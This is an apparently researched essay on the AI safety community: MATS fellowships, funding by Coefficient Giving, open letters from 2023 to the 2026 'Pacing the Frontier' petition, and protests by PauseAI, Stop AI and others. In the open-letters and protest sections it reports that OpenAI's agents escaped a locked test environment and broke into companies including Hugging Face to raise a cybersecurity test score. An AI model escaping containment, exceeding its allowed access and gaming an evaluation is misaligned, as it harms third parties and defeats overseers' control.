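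The Mississippi volunteers had to bring bail money and cover their own living costs, so anyone who turned up had already shown some commitment. Joining a well-paid fellowship doesn't show the same commitment, but many MATS fellows would apparently have come for much less. MATS surveyed its alumni after the summer of 2023, when it paid $40 an hour. On average they would have accepted $13.50, and 35 per cent said they would have taken part for nothing. However, they already knew what the programme had done for them, and the survey could not include people who had been put off by the pay. The rate later fell to $30, which made room for about 18 more fellows.

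Fellows work in a shared office, where full-time staff help them get to know one another. On its *Summer 2022* page, MATS claims that alumni say, years later, that these friendships had the largest effect on them. A 2025 survey of alumni only partly supports this. Asked what MATS had done for them, 32 people mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor, according to MATS's table of the responses. The survey was voluntary, and successful alumni were probably more likely to answer.

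The friendships continue outside the office. Transformer found that some researchers in effective altruist and rationalist circles live together, date each other and talk online only to each other. It also pointed out that academics marry each other often enough to have a name, the "two-body problem", for the difficulty of finding two jobs at one university. Shared houses are a familiar way for movements to keep people involved. A member who stops believing that AI is dangerous may therefore risk losing her friends and home as well as her job.

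### Papers and jobs

MATS has no equivalent of a doctorate's final examination, in which examiners, usually including someone from another department or university, decide whether to accept a thesis. In the winter of 2023–24, alumni marked the fellows' research plans and audiences scored their talks. Mentors judged that 77 per cent of the fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, but this was a forecast, and the mentors had chosen those fellows themselves.

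Researchers outside MATS can judge the fellows' work later, when it is published. MATS claims more than 215 publications in four years, with over 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59 (59 papers with at least 59 citations each). These totals are self-reported, and a few famous papers can account for much of a citation count. Even so, many other researchers have found the work worth citing. But there is only about one publication for every three alumni, so most fellows need other evidence of their ability when they look for their next job.

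MATS says that 75 per cent of the alumni who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent of alumni have co-founded an AI safety start-up that is still active. The 75 per cent figure does not separate charities from AI companies, or show how many alumni help to make AI systems more powerful. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2024, one of the 72 who replied (1.4 per cent) said they worked on AI capabilities. More than half of those asked did not reply, and someone who had gone to build more powerful models might have been less inclined to say so.

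Personal connections also help at this stage. Alex Altair, who was vetting applicants for his research group Dovetail, told Transformer that hiring is much easier when he already knows the person. New PhDs benefit from their supervisors' connections too, but they can also show employers who don't know them a thesis that took years to produce.

### How many people work on AI safety

The most detailed public count, from September 2025, puts the community at the equivalent of about 600 people working full-time in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy and campaigning. A 2022 count by the same person gave 300 and 100. Some of the growth is probably due to better searching, because the later count includes organisations the earlier one missed.

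The compiler looked for AI safety organisations with a search engine and an AI research tool, read their staff pages and publications, and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The resulting count is therefore closer to the number of people at known AI safety organisations than to the number of people doing safety research. It leaves out many Chinese groups and most people who study the same problems in computer science departments. The count included 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but a researcher there put the number at about 18.

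The count also includes people who might not want to belong to the AI safety community. Fifteen of them are at the AI Now Institute, which works on the present social harms of AI and has little in common with LessWrong. Another 25 are at a Cambridge research centre where, one insider guessed, perhaps a quarter of the work is relevant to AI safety.

Defining members by what they write about gives a much larger number. Of the regular conference authors in Roytburg and Miller's study, about 1,200 used only safety vocabulary and another 2,300 used both safety and ethics vocabulary. If membership instead means seeing AI safety as a shared task, nobody can determine it from a staff page or a list of papers, and the true figure could be above or below 1,100.

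MATS's own claims allow a rough check of the 2025 count. If about 400 of its alumni finished before 2026, then 75 per cent of them would be 300 people, more than a quarter of everyone counted. Either one fellowship has trained a surprisingly large share of the community, or the count is too low, or both.

### Where the money comes from

The largest known donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Since January 2024, it has given more than $205 million to charities, universities and individual researchers working on what it calls transformative AI, according to Transformer. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

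Coefficient Giving can provide money at nearly every stage of a researcher's career. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it was among the donors MATS thanked for their support in 2024, along with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. MATS also suggests it to applicants who need money for independent research or to develop their skills. A researcher might therefore train with its funding, live on one of its grants, join a charity it supports and read about her work in a publication it funds. She could be aware of its opinions even if it never interfered.

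Spending by other funders is harder to measure. AI companies rarely say what they spend on safety staff. In the 2025 count, university groups employ roughly a fifth of the technical researchers, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together employ about a seventh, which is probably an underestimate. The companies also lend their employees as mentors, a cost that wouldn't appear in any donor's accounts. Governments pay for some research through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, but according to Transformer, American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment work.

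### Recruits without professorships

MATS is almost exactly the kind of recruiting ground that Frickel and Gross argue helps a scientific/intellectual movement (SIM). In its *Summer 2026* announcement, MATS promised 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the most so far, and it has moved from two cohorts a year to three. Drexler's supporters had conferences but never had a comparable recruiting ground.

However, the theory is meant to explain how scholars are won over, which is different from recruiting people. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to view the community as they would "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among students. Applications to MATS also suggest that universities have become less wary. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across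 cohorts?* shows that the share of applicants with a doctoral-level education rose from 20 to 28 per cent between the sixth and ninth cohorts. Its table is missing a quarter of the tenth cohort's applicants, so it cannot show whether the rise continued.

The match on resources is partial. The community has money and jobs, but a twelve-week fellowship followed by a grant of six to twelve months is much less secure than the posts Hollaender and his colleagues held. A researcher who has to please a funder again next year will find it hard to tell that funder it is wrong.

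### Peers or donors

Donors do not always get the research they favour. In the winter of 2023–24, 52 per cent of the fellows' presentations at MATS were about interpretability. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for one branch of this research "misguided" and blamed Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers around them. MATS decided to reduce interpretability's share, and the advisers' ratings the following winter led it to accept relatively few interpretability researchers as mentors. Expert opinion seems to have curbed the enthusiasm for interpretability, but some of those experts worked for grant-makers, so we cannot separate their influence from that of donors.

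MATS mentors care about more than the cause. Some of the community's veterans complain that the program now admits too many skilled engineers who are not deeply worried about human extinction. Its defenders reply that most mentors want research ability and expect fellows to learn the rest on the job. The complaint suggests that AI safety is becoming more like an ordinary field.

Foundations have also paid for sciences that are now well established. In the 1930s the Rockefeller Foundation set out to bring the methods of physics and chemistry into biology. Warren Weaver, the mathematician who ran its natural sciences programme, picked the subject and many of the scientists, and in 1938 he called it "molecular biology". The young physicist Max Delbrück went to California on one of the foundation's fellowships and helped to create the modern genetics of viruses there. Historians still argue about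 how far Weaver steered the research. But chemists and geneticists whom the foundation had not funded could repeat the experiments, and the science continued after Weaver lost interest in it.

A single donor can therefore start a field without deciding what its members will conclude. But the scientists Weaver favoured depended on him less than most MATS fellows depend on their funders. Linus Pauling was already a leading chemist when Rockefeller money drew him towards proteins, and he would have remained one without it. His grants also did not rest on a forecast that his results might undermine. A safety researcher who finds that some danger is smaller than her donors feared has weakened the case for her next grant, unless those donors are unusually good at rewarding findings that contradict their beliefs.

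Molecular biologists gained further independence from philanthropists after the Second World War, when governments became the main funders and scientists sat on the panels that awarded the grants. For AI safety researchers, the alternative to philanthropy is a job at an AI company. A researcher who loses a donor's favour can show her papers to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which may hire her for her technical skill whatever the donor thinks, but she would then depend on a company whose products she is supposed to judge.

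## Open letters, from the 2023 pause letter to Pacing the Frontier

Safety researchers who depend on an AI company for their salaries can still appeal to people outside it. Since 2023 many of them have signed open letters, as have professors, entrepreneurs and, more recently, clergy and film actors. In these letters, scientists use the reputations they earned among colleagues who can test their work to persuade people who cannot.

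### Four requests

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, which had supported a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with a grant, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on sale.

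Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories at launch, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the institute later counted over 31,000. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that year. The letter also cited a paper on the harms of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others, who publicly objected that the letter neglected present harms.

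In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of academics and executives signed it. Time reported that they included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says that staff verified signatories by email or personal contact. The pause letter had at first carried some false names, including that of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety, though it is hard to tell how much the statement contributed.

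On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which made a much stronger demand than the institute's 2023 pause letter. It called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely, and strong public support for building it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day, and the institute's count later passed 134,000. In February 2026 the institute announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States.

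Employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI signed the fourth letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared on 28 July 2026. They warned that these companies might soon automate AI research, after which systems could improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing progress, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Employees had been circulating the petition before its launch, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

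A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the agents had broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Congressman Josh Gottheimer also supported it on 4 August, citing "the serious warnings from the people building them", according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). By then more than 1,300 employees had signed.

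### From experts to employees

| Letter | Addressed to | What it asked AI companies to do at once | Company heads who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI laboratories, then governments | Stop training the most powerful systems | Musk and the heads of some smaller companies |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nobody in particular | Nothing | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic) |
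| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody in particular | Stop developing superintelligence | None of those three |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | The US government | Nothing | Amodei |

The leaders of the largest AI companies have signed only letters that did not require them to change anything immediately, so their signatures are little evidence of what they would give up. They may have been sincere, since someone can accept that a risk is serious and still think a particular pause would be useless.

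Technology workers had written letters before, usually to their employers. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) surveyed six years of such activity. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing Project Maven, the company's AI work for the US Department of Defense. Two months later, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Also in April 2018, 50 researchers promised to boycott a South Korean university over its links with an arms company, and the university soon pledged not to work on autonomous weapons.

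Belfield's "AI community" is wider than the AI safety community, since it includes engineers who organised against weapons, censorship and sexual harassment. He attributed their successes to their expertise, which gave them good access to decision-makers on a new and uncertain subject, and to their bargaining power as workers. He defined bargaining power as the ability to impose costs on the other side for refusing to agree. AI companies depended on a few highly skilled people who were hard to replace, and consumer businesses such as Google also had to care about public opinion. But few of these workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements restricted what they could say, even after they left.

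Several of his expectations have held:

- He expected access to continue, and a congressman endorsed the 2026 letter within a week.
- He thought non-disclosure agreements would remain an obstacle. In 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic protested that such agreements stopped them from raising concerns in public. The Hill reported that six of the thirteen signed anonymously.
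- He expected new technical breakthroughs to keep creating new policy problems. The possible automation of AI research is one.

He was less sure that AI workers would stay united, especially over military work. In 2026 nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported that both companies were nonetheless negotiating for an arrangement that Anthropic had refused. Workers were still willing to organise, but fewer people signed this letter at the two companies combined than had signed the Maven letter at Google alone.

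Belfield's other open question was whether new graduates would weaken the bargaining power of skilled workers already in the industry. He didn't consider that AI might do the same. Alex Cloud, an Anthropic researcher who signed "Pacing the Frontier", commented that he no longer writes code and instead gives high-level instructions to Claude, the company's AI model. If the signatories are right about where this leads, their employers will need them less, and a threat to leave will be less effective.

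Bargaining theory also fits "Pacing the Frontier" badly because some of the signatories belong to management. The letter describes them all as employees, but they include Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and several of his co-founders. Anthropic's staff also did not have to win the company over, since it had suggested in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. Belfield notes that workers sometimes press a company to support a public policy, as some have done for gay rights. The letter is closer to that than to a strike threat, although Anthropic's chief executive already agreed with it.

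### Worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment

The letters are clearly political claims of the kind Charles Tilly described in his work on social movements. They also make some of the displays he thought movements use to prove themselves, though unevenly.

The letters' main strength is worthiness, since signatories list their job titles and prizes. The *Statement on Superintelligence* was also signed by clergy, one of Tilly's own examples of worthiness. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the statement, lists signatories including five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope. Prince Harry and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon also signed. Most of these people have no special knowledge of AI, so their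 signatures show that the worry is widespread but not that it is well founded.

Unity is harder to achieve. Supporters of the *Statement on Superintelligence* disagreed about what it meant, even though it was only one sentence long. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, while Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

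"Pacing the Frontier" brought together people who disagreed about much more, as their comments show. The GitHub user akrolsmir saved the list of signatories and their comments on launch day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" for the industry to try to build machines smarter than people when nobody knew how to control them. Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Danny Sawyer of Google thought slowing AI down could do more harm than good, but that a planned attempt would be better than a hasty one.

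The organisers worded the letter carefully so that all of them could sign it. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised them for asking only for preparation, for saying "pace" instead of "pause", and for not describing the full extent of the danger. Amodei and Chris Olah, who both signed, had made a similar choice ten years earlier in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

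Nate Soares of MIRI thought "Pacing the Frontier" was too ambiguous. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduced, he argued that the phrase "emerging risks" let the public think of models that hack other companies, while signatories could privately mean the end of humanity. He was still glad that the statement existed. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. Both may be right, but we learn less about what people believe from their signatures when the text they signed can be read in several ways.

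The number of signatories looks large or small depending on the comparison. Of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared similar totals with staff numbers from LinkedIn and estimated that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The DeepMind figure is especially rough because the signatories from Google include people outside DeepMind. According to Mowshowitz, senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than other staff, and a government may give more weight to a chief scientist's signature than to those of many sales staff.

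Commitment is the weakest of the four. Filling in an online form takes a minute, and 267 of the first signatories to "Pacing the Frontier" withheld their names. Anonymity is understandable in someone who fears for her job, but it means she does not put her reputation behind the claim. The researchers who threatened to boycott the Korean university and the 20,000 Google workers who walked out for a day in 2018 made a larger sacrifice. The signatories do have a lot to lose from a real slowdown. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, described many OpenAI and Anthropic employees as "soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires", and much of that wealth is in company shares. But signing the letter did not require them to sell a share or miss a day's work.

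### What a signature is evidence of

The Center for AI Safety meant its *Statement on AI Risk* to create "common knowledge" that many experts took extreme risks seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A researcher who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet because she thinks her colleagues would find it odd. Once hundreds of them have signed the same sentence, she can speak more freely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, said he signed "Pacing the Frontier" for the same reason. The letters' organisers do not claim that signatures prove anything about AI.

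Open letters can be poor evidence of what most experts think, because nobody records who declined to sign. Some people don't sign because they disagree, others because they never saw the text or fear their employers. The 134,000 signatures counted by the Future of Life Institute come from supporters among the general public, so even a much larger number wouldn't show what researchers believe.

Surveys can measure researchers' opinions better than open letters can, because they also reach people who would never sign one. In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results from 2,778 respondents, a response rate of about 15 per cent. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead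 to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, depending on how the question was worded. But about two-thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

These results support the extinction statement fairly well. The median respondent saw a one-in-twenty chance of extinction, and someone who believes that can reasonably call it a global priority. The results give the pause letter much less support. Asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, about 35 per cent chose slower than at present and 38 per cent chose faster. About 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, so safety research had much wider support than a slowdown.

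The survey also has weaknesses. Researchers interested in the future of AI may have been more likely to reply, and the respondents answered before the advances that alarmed the 2026 signatories. Their forecasts also depended heavily on how the question was worded. The combined forecast put even odds on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047 and on every occupation being fully automatable by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. A survey shows how common a belief is among experts, but answers that vary this much with wording suggest that many respondents had not worked out their beliefs in detail.

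Employees of AI companies may also know things that the average published researcher does not. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training for Anthropic's models, wrote that the models do more of the work every month and that his team's progress has sped up significantly. His signature gives outsiders a hint of what he has seen, but he works for a company that benefits when people believe its models are powerful, and outsiders cannot examine the data that colleagues in an academic field would ask him for.

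### Protest or public relations

That commercial interest is the basis of an old objection. When the heads of the AI companies signed the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and a company that asks for future government action can continue as before in the meantime. "Pacing the Frontier" is easier to read this way because Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and protests rarely have the support of the people they are meant to restrain. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* instead doubted that a government hostile to international cooperation would respond, and called the petition a gesture its signatories "must know is futile".

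Defenders of the letter reply that the companies are racing each other. If one slows down alone, a less careful rival may overtake it, so each can sincerely want a limit on all of them while refusing to limit itself. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that outside experts think the companies need a neutral, government-backed party to verify that everyone is slowing down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, thought the letter read almost like "a call for help". The timing also makes marketing an unlikely motive, since few companies would want to advertise that their model had broken into another business.

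The race explains why companies ask for government help, but companies that waited for Washington would be using it as an excuse not to do what they could do themselves. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, so a company can stop for a while without an international agreement. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

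It is unclear whether the letter can influence the government. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on managers. His example was OpenAI in November 2023, when nearly all the employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He compared "Pacing the Frontier" to physicists' letters against nuclear weapons, which had little effect. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists on the American atomic bomb project petitioned President Truman about using the bomb against Japan, but the petition never reached him. Belfield gives a more hopeful precedent, the 1972 treaty limiting defences against nuclear missiles. Scientists and strategists played an important part in that treaty, and they had years of contact with officials on both sides rather than relying on a letter.

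Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that officials know they lack expertise and that credible public warnings make it easier for them to justify acting. Gottheimer's statement is a small example, since he used the employees' warnings to argue for mandatory rules, which the letter had not requested.

The public relations objection also applies less to Google's signatories than to Anthropic's. Anthropic's employees were supporting a position their company had already taken. Metz and Ghaffary report that Google, asked about the petition, said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely. The Google employees who signed under their own names on the first day were asking for more than their employer was willing to endorse.

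## PauseAI and Stop AI: street protest and the dispute over a mass movement

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked their government to prepare for a slowdown. Other campaigners want AI companies to stop now, and have demanded this outside the companies' offices. They march, chant, fast and sometimes block doors, so they fit Charles Tilly's definition of a social movement better than anyone else in the AI safety community. There are few of them, and some of their potential allies don't want their numbers to grow.

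### The groups and their quarrel over the law

PauseAI is the best established of these groups. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in 2023, and that year's pause letter inspired its main demand. It is a network of national organisations, and the leaders of the two most prominent came from the AI safety community. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Holly Elmore, who leads the American branch, has a background in effective altruism and animal welfare. Joseph Miller, who leads the British branch, is a safety researcher studying for a doctorate at Oxford. PauseAI rejects the label "anti-AI" and says most of its members are optimistic about technology.

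| Group | Main demand | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems | Legal protests, lobbying, training for organisers |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human ability | Blockades and other non-violent law-breaking |
| ControlAI | Political action on the risk of extinction | Advertising and meetings with legislators, but no demonstrations |
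| Pull the Plug | Citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how AI develops | Marches that bring different causes together |
| Stop the AI Race | At first, a promise from each AI company to pause if the others do | Marches between company offices |

PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. According to PauseAI, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal action. In February 2025 police arrested Reichstadter and two other Stop AI protesters who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

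Stop AI has also treated the rest of the community as an opponent. In the same month as the blockade, one of its protesters climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called a speaker a murderer. The speaker chairs a trust that helps govern Anthropic. Émile Torres, a leading critic of effective altruism, has been among the group's most prominent supporters. Mario Diani's definition of a social movement requires even quarrelling factions to feel that they are on the same side. Stop AI has shown little sign of seeing safety researchers as allies, so it may belong to a separate movement that shares their fear.

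PauseAI is much closer to researchers and politicians. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British group's own account, describes how the group proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches. Two months later it ran a training event in Brussels, which ended with a public conference at the European Parliament. Stuart Russell spoke there. Much of this is ordinary lobbying. ControlAI, which grew out of the AI start-up Conjecture, focuses even more on lobbying. It flew a blimp over the 2023 AI Safety Summit, but its main achievement has been persuading British MPs and members of the House of Lords to sign a statement on the risk of extinction.

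Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, estimate that civic safety initiatives receive less than 0.1 per cent of global AI funding. They work for Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. Its founder used to work with the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Companies spend so much on AI that even a well-funded campaign could fall below 0.1 per cent, so the figure is a poor guide to any one group's budget.

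### Hunger strikes and marches

In September 2025 Reichstadter and two others went on hunger strike outside the offices of AI companies. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London. He told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that he had attended a brief PauseAI protest and found it too easy to ignore. To put pressure on a company, he said, you have to come every day and be annoying. These strikers addressed the companies directly, whereas climate activists have usually fasted to influence governments.

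Going without food is a strong display of what Tilly called commitment. Its effect on the companies is doubtful. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about a collective pause, and he answered, "I think so." Trazzi's supporters cite this reply, but it was an interview remark, and Hassabis had signed the extinction statement more than two years before anyone fasted outside his office.

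On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, had set up Pull the Plug a few months earlier. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the peak crowd at about 300. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, including people who came only for the discussion afterwards. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people.

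The organisers had reached people well outside the AI safety community, and the marchers had come for many reasons. A picture-book illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". Others worried about data centres' water use, and a lecturer who had won a court case against Apple spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. One man with a master's degree in computational intelligence said he feared being turned into paperclips, as in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was widely reported that week, but the marchers the reporter asked about it had not been following it.

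Trazzi's new group, Stop the AI Race, held its first San Francisco march in March 2026, from Anthropic's office to OpenAI's and then to xAI's. Trazzi counted nearly 200 people and called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Transformer estimated between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, and described the marchers as mostly men and nearly all white. Elmore and MIRI president Nate Soares spoke.

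Estimates for the group's next march, on 11 July, vary even more. Financial Express reported about 400 people, and the German site rf-news reported about 350 in its article *San Francisco*. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* took its lower figure from the San Francisco Chronicle. Depending on the estimate, attendance had doubled since March or barely changed. PauseAI and Stop AI both supported the march, although PauseAI's American branch had said eight months earlier that it did not work with Stop AI. Aleesa Carbo, a MATS fellow who marched, doubted that demonstrations alone would change much, but thought they might lead people to contact their representatives.

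Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Social Change Lab had argued in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence, that movements often grow after a "trigger event", as the anti-nuclear movement did after Chernobyl, and that AI had not yet had one. The break-in was a plausible candidate, but it did not draw large crowds in San Francisco. In September dozens of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to City Hall and asked the mayor to declare a local AI emergency, according to Mediafax's *„Extincția este pe masă”*. On 14 November about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI, according to an AFP report in La Nación, *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*.

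The campaign did spread to more places. The November protest took place in about 20 cities at once. Organisers counted about 100 people in Paris, and Soares joined a similar demonstration in Washington. PauseAI's British branch held another march in London that month. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* put the crowd at "hundreds", so it could have been larger or smaller than the one in February.

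### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht made his case in September 2025, so the 2026 marches are a first test of what he expected. He first argued that people join a movement for a specific policy demand and measure success by it, so changing it can feel like betrayal. In AI, the useful demand keeps changing with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a legal threshold for the computing power used in training, would already be asking for something unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could measure success by the number of deaths, but nobody can count reductions in the risk of extinction.

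Stop the AI Race changed its request repeatedly in eight months. In March it wanted a conditional promise from company heads, and in July an international agreement to halt the development of more powerful models. In September it added an emergency declaration by the city. By November it wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. No public split followed, which counts against Leicht's view. But a few hundred dedicated people are easier to redirect than a few hundred thousand, and most of these requests amount to "stop", a demand simple enough to survive changes in the technology. Leicht thinks such simplicity is also a weakness, because a politician can satisfy a crowd that wants "AI regulation" with a law that does nothing about the most dangerous systems.

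He also expected other causes to take over the movement, because anger about jobs, the environment or big companies moves more people than arguments about loss of control. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, shared the worry. He told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem would overwhelm such an alliance, and gave the argument over data centres' water use as an example. The London march in February partly supports the prediction, since other causes had joined but had not displaced the concern about extinction. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction at that march, and so did all three marchers whom Yeni Şafak quoted in November.

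A mass movement depends largely on whether people with different worries want the same remedy. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab pointed out that climate campaigners disagree about a great deal but all want to slow and reverse global warming. PauseAI's American branch similarly accepts members with any reason for concern, provided they support a pause. However, a pause would not pay illustrators for pictures that AI companies have already used, and paying them through a copyright settlement would not make superintelligence any safer. If a government offered one group what it wanted, that group might stop campaigning.

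Leicht's third argument is that paid campaigns would discredit existing public support. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. He believes senators listened to the ban's opponents because the opposition looked spontaneous, and that the ban's supporters would have dismissed opposition visibly organised by safety donors. He concedes in a footnote that PauseAI took part in the campaign against the ban, but on a much smaller scale than Steve Bannon and his allies. The vote therefore does not show what would happen if donors played a large role.

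The investor Marc Andreessen has already made this accusation, although no mass movement yet exists. Transformer reports that he called efforts to communicate AI risks "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". Avoiding street protest would therefore not protect the community from the charge, though a large, donor-funded campaign would make it more believable. Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for a real constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against images of child sexual abuse. Such groups are harder for another cause to capture, but opponents could make the same complaint about their funding if safety donors paid for many of them.

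### Has expert lobbying failed?

John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, answers people like Leicht by asking how their expert approach is going and saying, "You're stuck." He worked in television until an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky alarmed him in 2023. Extinction is still his main concern, but he wants to "take side roads" by approaching people who worry about their children or about a data centre near their homes.

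Experts have achieved more than this suggests. President Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to report on their most powerful models, Britain created a government body to test such models, and the European Union's AI Act included safety tests that the community had argued for. But these gains have been easy to reverse. Trump cancelled the order, and the EU has delayed and weakened parts of the Act. Sherman's argument would be stronger if he said that experts can win a policy but have too few voters behind them to keep it.

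Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will legislate on AI in any case and that the organised constituencies that turn up will shape the result. He called the reluctance to organise a kind of "anti-politics". His argument depends on legislators responding to such constituencies. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the outcomes of nearly 1,800 American policy questions with what different groups wanted. After accounting for the wishes of rich people and interest groups, they found that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Organised groups did have influence, particularly those representing business. This supports McCoy on the need to organise, but also suggests that AI companies will be better at it. Leading the Future, a network of political funds that backs the industry's candidates, claims to have raised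 $140 million.

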